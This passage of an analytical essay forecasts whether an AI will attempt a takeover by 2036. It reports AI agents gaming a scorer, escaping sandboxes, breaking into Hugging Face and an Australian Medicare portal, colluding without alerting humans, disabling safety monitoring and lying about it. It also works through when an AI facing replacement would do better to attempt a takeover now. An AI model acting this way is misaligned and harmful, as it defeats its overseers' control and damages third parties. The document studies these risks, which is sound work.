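| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
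| METR's overall judgement, using evidence it couldn't publish | About 2 times |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Most of METR's other analyses, which made different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, fitted the data about equally well. The team members did not all agree on the twofold figure, and they said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily check the answer.

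METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first would weaken the case for a doubling, while the second would leave it largely intact.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress became faster or only jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models in METR's data make that explanation much harder to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before, which would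 still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. This matters because a faster pace might continue into 2027, while a one-time jump would not repeat.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One employee named hiring as probably the biggest cause. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. The same calculation gives only 1.3 times on the analysis that includes all developers.

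Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate r. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that finding either.

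### From a doubled pace to superintelligence in a year

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Software is only one source of AI progress, and growth in training compute has not sped up. If software and compute each used to supply half of the progress, software must now improve three times as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

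Labour is in turn only one input to software research. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so making software progress two to three times faster would take roughly four to nine times as much labour (the square of the speed-up). With Greenblatt's weight of 0.6 for labour, it would take about three to six times as much.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI has to add more and more labour to keep up the new pace, so the boost today must be larger than it was at the start. Cotra estimates that it must be roughly tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed. That would help far more than having ten times as many employees.

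Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People can overestimate how much a tool helps them, and being faster at their own tasks doesn't mean that the company's models improve as quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic has also suggested a fourfold increase in effective working speed, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even that very unlikely.

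Cotra extrapolates further, writing that if the acceleration compounds, extending it implies superintelligence within a year. It compounds only if r is high enough, meaning that each improvement in AI speeds up researchers enough to more than offset both the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the shortage of chips. METR's data show that the boost has grown, but they can't show that it will keep growing at the same rate.

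If a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace of progress, that can also support the skeptics. On Cotra's own assumptions, most of the extra labour has little effect because chips are scarce, new ideas get harder to find, and part of progress comes from training compute. Doubling the pace again would take a much larger increase in labour. AI may well provide it, since AI systems are easy to copy and each generation is more capable.

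### Google DeepMind's steadier record

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

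The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* ("Why Is Gemini Suddenly Doing Well Again", 2026) contrasts the remark with an August report in which the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory.

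Both statements may be true. AI could have become important to DeepMind's research after the period the October report covered, or it could do a large share of the work without speeding up the research as a whole. But the steady index is better evidence, at least for the period up to October, because "a major factor" is not a measurement and the head of a laboratory that has just recovered has reasons to describe its methods as advanced.

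DeepMind's record also shows why the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research. If programming was never the slowest step, automating it does little to speed up research. Anthropic may have found better uses for AI labour than DeepMind, or have better AI. METR's main analysis may also overstate Anthropic's acceleration, which would fit the lower figure METR found when it included other developers.

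### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A third set of data comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, and pretraining loss measures how badly they do it. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The later decline was 7.1 times as fast, whereas ordinary scaling laws predict a slowdown.

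This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, because the starting point was unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later stages of training. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point more generally in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saying that loss does not depend on that stage at all.

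In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the sudden change, one that doesn't depend on AI doing research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power it already had. The timing fits, because OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw presents this as the explanation that others must improve on, but doesn't claim that it is certainly right.

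The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it divides text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Broader measures of OpenAI's models show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on an answer. If so, a model could become much better at prediction without an equal gain on tasks where it can reason at length. Whatever the reason, a takeover would need abilities closer to those tasks than to predicting the next piece of code.

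### What a doubled pace reveals about r

Suppose that cumulative research effort had been doubling every year, and that AI then doubled the amount of new effort but gave no further boost. Software would at first improve twice as fast as it would have without AI. The speedup would fall to 1.33 times after a year and 1.14 times after two, because the larger flow of effort would be adding to a much larger total. These figures are the same for every value of r, so seeing software improve twice as fast at one moment would not help distinguish r = 0.5 from r = 2.

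A pace that stays doubled for a year is more informative, since the boost from AI must then have kept growing. But the boost could have grown either because AI got better at the work it already did, which would continue after full automation, or because AI took over more kinds of work, which must end once it does everything. So a company's research could accelerate until full automation and then slow down because r was below 1 all along.

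Partial automation can also hide how strong the feedback loop would be under full automation. If people still have to choose the experiments and approve the results, they limit the pace of the whole process, and progress may accelerate sharply when AI takes over those last tasks. METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself is consistent with this possibility.

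The doubled pace is evidence against the tightest limit that a shortage of chips might put on research. If unlimited labour could never raise research input more than twofold, software progress at two to three times its old rate would already be at or beyond that limit, and METR would probably have noticed. The faster pace doesn't rule out a limit of 10 or 20 times, which could still stop an explosion early.

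It also makes full automation look closer. Someone who saw a 40% chance of full automation by 2030, and a 50% chance of acceleration if that happened, would have put the chance of an explosion at 20%. If they raised the 40% to 60% because of METR's report, the chance of an explosion would rise to 30%, even if they had learned nothing about r.

Direct evidence about r would come from timing several doublings of software after a company had fully automated its AI research, with its stock of chips fixed, to see whether each was faster than the last. If software had been doubling every six months and automation sped this up eightfold, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, the first doubling would take about three weeks. By the time anyone could tell r = 1.2 from r = 0.8, the company might already have AI far more capable than the AI it first trusted with its research.

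## Whether an AI would try, and when

An AI able to take over the world might not try. Whether it tried would depend on what it wanted, how it judged its chances, and what it expected to happen if it held back.

### Why an AI might want control

An AI could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power helps with most other goals. An AI that wants to prove theorems, earn money or score well on tests can do more of it with more computers, as long as its developers don't switch it off. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith told Patel that an agent will often like the world better if it controls everything than if it remains an instrument of someone else's will.

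This argument applies to an AI whose goals extend beyond its current task, and training may produce such goals unintentionally. Learning from human text gives a language model human concepts such as teamwork and sacrifice. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, and Cotra argues in Patel (2026), *Ajeya Cotra*, that the whole point of this stage is to produce software that pursues goals creatively.

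Developers choose what to reward but don't directly choose a model's goals. Suppose one model learns to do what people want and another learns to get high scores by any means available. If graders miss the second model's tricks, which researchers call reward hacking, both models earn the same rewards. A model whose main goal was high scores would have a reason to control the computers and people that determine them, even though no developer meant to give it one.

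Christiano told Patel in 2026 that, for the next few generations of models, fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help narrow the gap between scoring well and doing what people mean. But he doesn't expect any current method to be enough for superintelligence. A grader can penalise only what it can detect. Once an AI does work that neither people nor weaker AIs can check, better grading may only teach it to avoid the tricks that get caught.

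Bensinger and colleagues are more certain. They think that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones if it were built with anything like today's methods.

### Whether AIs would stay friendly

Developers also train their models towards human values, and today's models mostly behave well. If that training keeps working, an AI that becomes able to take over might not try to.

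Alignment might not have to work perfectly. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, responded to a central argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that an AI with motives very unlike a person's could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Its values might look monstrous if it used them to redesign the universe, but its developers need it to behave well only in the situations it will face, and they can also limit what it is able to do. If that gave them safe help from one generation of AI, they could use that help to make the next generation safe.

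The situations that matter most are also the hardest to recreate in tests. No AI has yet had a real opportunity to take over the world, and a capable AI might recognise a simulated one.

In their conversation with Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well AIs would treat people after becoming far more numerous and intelligent than them, and about how much weight to give the fact that current AIs seem pretty nice. They discussed whether superintelligence would be more like humanity's descendants or like invaders, and whether AIs would become less nice as they gained power.

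The good behavior of today's models is weak evidence of how an AI would behave if nobody could correct it. An AI that wanted power would have reason to behave well until it could win, as in Karnofsky's scenario. The good behavior is still some evidence, because if models were widely pretending, people who read their private reasoning should find plans against humans. Investigators who read a great deal of that reasoning in 2026 found very few such plans.

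The evidence also becomes more outdated with each new model. By 2036 there will have been many generations of models, perhaps trained by quite different methods. A software explosion would produce several generations within a year or so, giving developers less time to notice if one was worse than the last.

### When trying beats waiting

An AI that wanted control would still have to decide when to act. Carlsmith mentioned three things it would weigh: how much it would gain, how likely it was to succeed, and how good its alternative was. It should try now if:

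p × S + (1 − p) × F > W

Here p is the AI's chance of success, S is the value it places on success, F is the value of a failed attempt, and W is the value of waiting, including the value of any later attempt.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It has a 10% chance of success today, so trying now is worth 10. It should wait, because if it is still running in a year, its chance will have risen to 50% and an attempt will be worth 50.

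Now suppose there is a 90% chance that its developers will replace it within the year. The new model would have different goals, and the AI values a world with that model in its place at only 2. Waiting is then worth:

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8

That is less than 10, so the AI should act now, even though it will probably fail. Small changes to the example can reverse the decision.

| What the AI expects over the next year | Trying now | Waiting |
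|---|---|---|
| Its developers keep it running | 10 | 50 |
| 90% chance of replacement by a model with other goals | 10 | 6.8 |
| The same, but it values a world with the new model at 6 instead of 2 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 90% chance of replacement, but half the possible new models share its goals and would have the same 50% chance | 10 | 28.4 |
| No replacement, but an 85% chance that a rival AI takes control first and leaves it with nothing | 10 | 7.5 |

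The third row shows why partly successful alignment could help. An AI that is fairly content with the world people are making has more to lose from a failed attempt, even if it would still prefer to be in charge.

In the fourth row, the AI can wait because a successor might complete the takeover. An AI that could influence the training of the next model would have even less reason to rush. Preventing AIs from tampering with their successors therefore removes a dangerous way to take over, but it might also make a desperate early attempt more likely.

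The speed of AI progress affects both how much an AI gains by waiting and how soon it is likely to be replaced. In the example, the AI's prospects improve so quickly that it should act at once only if its chance of being replaced exceeds 83%. If its chance of success would rise only to 20% in a year, that threshold would fall to 56%. Slower progress therefore gives the AI less reason to wait, but it also means that developers replace their models less often, which reduces the pressure to act. An explosion would improve the prospects of any AI that lasted, but it would also shorten the life of each model.

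### Attempts that come too early

An AI's decision to attempt a takeover depends on its own estimate of its chances, which could be badly wrong. If several AIs want control and some judge their own strength more accurately than others, the first to try will tend to be one that overestimates its strength, so it may not be typical of the rest.

The chance that at least one AI makes this mistake depends heavily on how many AIs there are. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each AI has a 1% chance of making it. If the AIs are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with 5 AIs and over 99% with 500. But copies of one model share the same training and many of the same blind spots, so they are not independent. A million copies might be equivalent to only a few independent AIs, and if one copy made the mistake, they might all make it.

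An AI could be brilliant but too inexperienced to judge its chances of taking over. Training improves judgement most in tasks with quick feedback, such as programming, trading or winning an argument online. It offers far less practice at fighting a war, or at keeping power stations running after their human operators are gone. An AI that has often succeeded at tasks with quick feedback might come to expect success at nearly everything.

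One objection is that such a capable AI is unlikely to misjudge its chances so badly. Developers and markets also tend to weed out AIs with bad judgement, since an overconfident trading system loses money and an overconfident research assistant wastes computing power. This should make AIs better at judging their chances in general, but it depends on observing the results of their decisions, and AIs don't get to practise takeovers.

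An AI might also attempt a takeover knowing that its chances were poor. It might expect to be replaced, as in the example, or it might fear that another AI would act first if several companies had AIs with different goals. A careful AI could then make the same reckless attempt as an overconfident one.

An AI would also have strong reasons to wait. Its chances improve as people hand over more work, infrastructure and weaponry to AI. A failed attempt would also alert humans, who would probably tighten their controls on every other AI, though this matters little to an AI unless it hopes a later model will share its goals. More speculatively, AIs with different goals might reach an unspoken bargain in which the weaker ones hold back and whichever eventually wins gives them part of what they wanted.

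None of the reasons for acting early requires a software intelligence explosion. They apply if AI keeps improving at its recent pace and a few models become very capable in some ways while remaining naive in others. Such an AI could attempt a takeover before people shut it down, or it could do serious damage and then stop working because it couldn't maintain the machines it ran on. Either way, the attempt would have failed, possibly years before any explosion.

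The chance of an attempt by 2036 can therefore be much higher than the chance of a takeover. To use another invented number, a 5% chance each year would give about a 40% chance over ten years. This calculation leaves out how people would be likely to respond to a first attempt. They might impose much stricter controls, or a company might dismiss the attempt as a bug.

Forecasters also have to decide which attempts are serious enough to count. In 2023 someone set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter. If that counts, there has already been an attempt.

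### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about what AI agents do with unexpected freedom comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specific weakness to break into a specific program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of these tasks were unintentionally impossible.

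Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

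Within hours they had found a shortcut that produced the right answer to any task, so most of them weren't looking for answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had used the shortcut, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators had AI examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

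| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
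| To help other agents | 21 |

None of these is a wish for power over people, but the third and fourth rows fit the argument that power helps with most goals. Many agents wanted access and resources before they knew what they would do with them. Cotra told Patel that this was among the features that worried her most, along with the length of the agents' projects, which lasted days or longer. The reward hacks of a year earlier had typically taken minutes.

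Some of the agents also reasoned like the AI in the invented example. One abandoned a risky experiment because it put the danger to its own task above 10% and the likely benefit below 5%. Others believed they had spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they shouldn't have, and they were more willing to take risks for the group. One of these had a large budget left, and other agents pressed it to end its run early for an experiment. It agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Its willingness to gamble when it thought it had little to lose fits the replacement argument, although it was trying to help the other agents and not to seize anything for itself.

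The agents also made large mistakes. Their whole campaign rested on a wrong guess about the people and systems around them. OpenAI's scorer did not read the record of an agent's work, so they could have got perfect scores within hours by submitting the answers they already had. In another case, agents confidently predicted when their computers would next restart, on very little evidence, and were wrong. These mistakes mildly support the idea that capable agents can overrate their understanding where they get little feedback.

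Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but most carried on. One decided to stay out of it. In another case, an agent asked the group for permission to email a stranger about access to data, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulative. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

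The investigation has important limits. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, to read the records. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, so nobody outside OpenAI can test whether it would behave the same way elsewhere.

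### Why the agents behaved this way

Patel had doubted that an AI would commit a serious crime to do well on a test, since the test seems so trivial. He changed his mind after studying the incident. He argued that the agents had been through long training in which success at such tasks was nearly all that mattered, and that sometimes they could succeed only by cheating.

OpenAI's report gives some support to this. According to Cotra, it describes training runs that directly rewarded some of the behaviour, including unauthorised message boards and attempts to break out of restricted environments. Training can't have rewarded the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face before. She thinks the agents combined habits from training with a general ability to plan, as people combine instincts with long-term ambitions.

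This behavior also doesn't seem to have been limited to hacking tests. OpenAI reported another case in which an agent given an impossible biology task broke out of its restricted environment. Cotra thinks the impossibility of the task mattered more than its subject.

The agents' cooperation was harder to foresee. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, and none informed, although people who doubt that AIs could conspire often point out that one informer would be enough to expose the plot. Patel suggests that training had made the agents cooperative and that copies of a single model tend to reach the same decision. If so, a large population of AIs gives less protection against a conspiracy than a large population of people would, unless it includes models with quite different training.

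### A test score or a bid for control

The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators don't describe the attack as an attempt to take over the world. Each agent had a limited budget, and most had no apparent aim beyond the end of the exercise. They constantly worked around automated security checks but seldom reasoned about hiding from people. Cotra told Patel that some agents later gained control of the computer cluster they were running on, but were so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff noticed and shut them down very quickly.

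She finds this only slightly reassuring. The agents knew a good deal about people, since the same models can work as chatbots and give relationship advice. They concentrated on the scorer because of a paper they had read about the test. If the paper had mentioned human reviewers, she thinks the agents might well have put similar effort into deceiving them. That is a guess, and nobody has been able to rerun the test to check it.

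In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the attack felt more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, AI agents would probably be able to set up a lasting operation inside an AI company, running on its computers without its knowledge. The agents might then recruit each new model and gradually gain control over the company, but she did not forecast a takeover by early 2027.

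This route could benefit from a software explosion but might not need one. Cotra thinks a hidden group could wait while the company's models improved, whether that took months or years. Slower progress would give people more chances to discover the group, though she doubts that doubling the time would guarantee discovery. A hidden group that recruits its successors has little to fear from being replaced, so it can wait.

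Her comparison with takeover is more an impression than a measurement. A reader of her post questioned the term "rogue agency", suggesting that the system may just be trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator help it do so. This is a fair account of the July attack. It is less reassuring about the future, because an agent that hides and gathers resources to finish a task can do as much damage as one whose goal is power. But the distinction affects how to prevent such behaviour. If impossible tasks and carelessly designed rewards caused most of it, developers can fix much of the problem.

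Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also called the attack a warning shot, and reported that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### The other cases of 2026

The Hugging Face incident was the largest of many. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor.

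On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases that come closer to what an AI preparing a takeover would do. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). Weakening a monitor would help an AI with almost any hidden aim, so the act is weak evidence of any particular aim. The false denial is harder to explain by persistence alone.

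Anthropic reported similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

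Two companies that train their AIs separately both found them habitually pushing past obstacles to finish a task. This habit is common enough to matter and could lead an AI to seize resources. None of the published cases shows an AI pursuing lasting control over people. The cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often such behaviour occurs, because the companies chose which ones to publish and could publish only those they had noticed.

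### Kaplan's skepticism

Jerry Kaplan thinks the idea that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity is complete nonsense. In Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he calls the public debate a clown show in which communities with different interests stir up fear. Kaplan, who is not the Kaplan who works at Anthropic, received one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, co-founded several technology companies and teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford.

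He doesn't think AI is harmless. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and thinks agents are different. He wants people to concentrate on near and obvious risks, such as cybersecurity and product liability. The Hugging Face attack involved both, because a company ran a dangerous product without adequate containment and the product damaged somebody else's property.

Kaplan is right that nothing in the 2026 incidents suggests an AI became conscious and resented its makers, but the argument for expecting a takeover attempt doesn't depend on either. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected the break-in to help with their task, not because they had a grievance against it. To rule out an attempt by 2036, Kaplan would also have to show that no AI will come to treat control over people as useful in the same way.

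His preference for ordinary security and liability law may still lead to much the same precautions. Better containment, financial penalties for escapes and no longer giving AIs impossible tasks would make both another incident like the one at Hugging Face and a takeover attempt less likely.

The two readings could lead to very different forecasts for the same future event. Suppose that in 2028 a few thousand agents run inside an AI company for months, hiding from its staff and helping one another pass tests. They aren't seeking control of the world, so they have not attempted a takeover. Kaplan could call this a serious security failure, and Cotra could call it the first stage of a takeover, even if the agents never planned the later stages.

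## Published estimates and what each one measures

Nobody seems to have published a probability that an AI will attempt a takeover by a given date. The campaign group PauseAI predicts in *ai takeover* that some superintelligent agent will attempt one, but gives no probability. The published figures are for a successful takeover, human extinction, or "doom", a looser term that can include either. A forecast of attempts by 2036 has to start from those figures.

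Many of the figures date from autumn 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote in a post that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no percentage (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). The headline figure of more than 10% came from Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a similar figure that month and called it "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

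Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of AISI, followed with an essay in TIME, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave his estimate at a summit on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). In November Christiano gave Patel a one-year figure for takeover. He gave a three-year figure in his Toronto lectures, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

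Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, listed his estimate in June in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave a ten-year estimate in an online discussion of a survey of AI safety leaders. A blogger reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book gave a much lower estimate. Two larger surveys appear in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

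| Source | Date | Event | Condition | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI takeover | None | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI takeover | Developers go at full speed | 1 year | Significantly above 10% |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence exists | No slowdown | 1 year | About 1 in 3 |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI takeover | AI companies take no proactive steps | 3 years | Near 50% |
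| Christiano | Apr 2023 | AI takeover | None | None | 22% |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | None | 10 years | About 35% |
| Alexander | June 2026 | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | AI passes that point, with no pause or nuclear war | None | 20% |
| Reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | None | None | 2.6% |
| Hubinger | Sept 2026 | AI kills all humans | None | 10 years | Over 10% |
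| Turner | Oct 2026 | AI kills humanity | None | 10 years | 1 in 3 |
| Nanda | Sept 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | None | None reported | At least 10% |
| Irving | Oct 2026 | Superintelligent AI kills all humans | None | None reported | About 50% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | None | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or something similar | None | None, or 100 years | Median 5%, or 10% on one wording |
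| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 1%, 5%, 10% |
| The same panel | May–June 2026 | The same | Slow AI progress | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.08%, 1%, 2% |

Several well-known estimates don't fit in the table because it is unclear what event they refer to. People in the field often quote a "p(doom)", which some use to mean extinction and others use to include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives figures of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Amodei and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

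### Christiano's figures together

Christiano's November figures are more consistent than they look, because only his one-in-three chance of superintelligence assumes that developers won't slow down. In a September statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that he expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". If "expects" means a chance of at least a half, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence implies a takeover risk of at least 17% if developers don't slow down. That fits his remark to Patel that the risk would then be significantly above 10%. This check is rough, because superintelligence might arrive in the eleventh month and take control in the fourteenth.

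The three-year figure also assumes that companies do little. A steady risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, and reaching 50% would take about 21% a year. The difference between Christiano's 10% and 50% may come more from the assumption about companies than from an expectation that the danger will grow steeply in 2028 and 2029.

His worry is about the very short term, and the yearly risk might drop sharply if humanity got through that period with its AI under control. It would therefore be a mistake to extend his 10% to ten years by assuming the same risk every year, which would give 65%.

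Christiano's estimates of April 2023 had no calendar deadline. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, made up of a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over and a 7% chance that those systems would stay under control but build smarter ones that did not. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. The 46% included many disasters that involve no AI takeover. Any of these three figures could have been reported as his "p(doom)" in 2023.

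Christiano's estimate of near 50% assumes "no proactive steps", so it is more comparable to his 2023 estimate for a world that made "no effort" to avoid takeover than to his 22% from that year. For that world, he gave about 50% for takeover by AI systems that humans had built. The two conditions may not mean quite the same thing, but the most obvious change is that the new figure covers three years and the old one had no deadline. Much of his change of mind may therefore concern how soon the danger arrives.

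He asked readers in 2023 to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He wrote that he might give 33%, 50% or 66% for the same thing on different days.

### From takeover to extinction and back

Shlegeris's 35% comes closest to answering the ten-year question, because it is an unconditional estimate of the chance of an AI takeover within ten years. A takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. Greenblatt, his colleague at Redwood Research, guesses that one would kill about half of the people then living, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone. Shlegeris mostly agrees. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

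The 9% includes extinction that would happen after the next ten years, because Greenblatt counts any extinction within 300 years of a takeover. He expects most of the deaths within a few years but thinks the last ones could take considerably longer. Shlegeris could therefore consistently give one interviewer 35% for takeover by 2036 and another 5% for extinction by 2036.

Estimating the chance of takeover from the chance of extinction is harder, because forecasters disagree about how deadly a takeover would be. In 2023 Christiano gave an 11% chance that most humans would die because of an AI takeover, half of his 22% chance of a takeover. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has put the chance of doom at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, which implies at least a 75% chance that doom would mean extinction.

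If Hubinger's "more than 10%" is exactly 10% and comes entirely from AI seizing power, the implied chance of takeover within ten years depends on how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. It is about 13% if three in four takeovers would do so, and 40% if one in four would. The same 10% is therefore consistent with a takeover estimate either lower or higher than Shlegeris's. Some of the 10% may instead come from people using AI as a weapon, which would lower both results.

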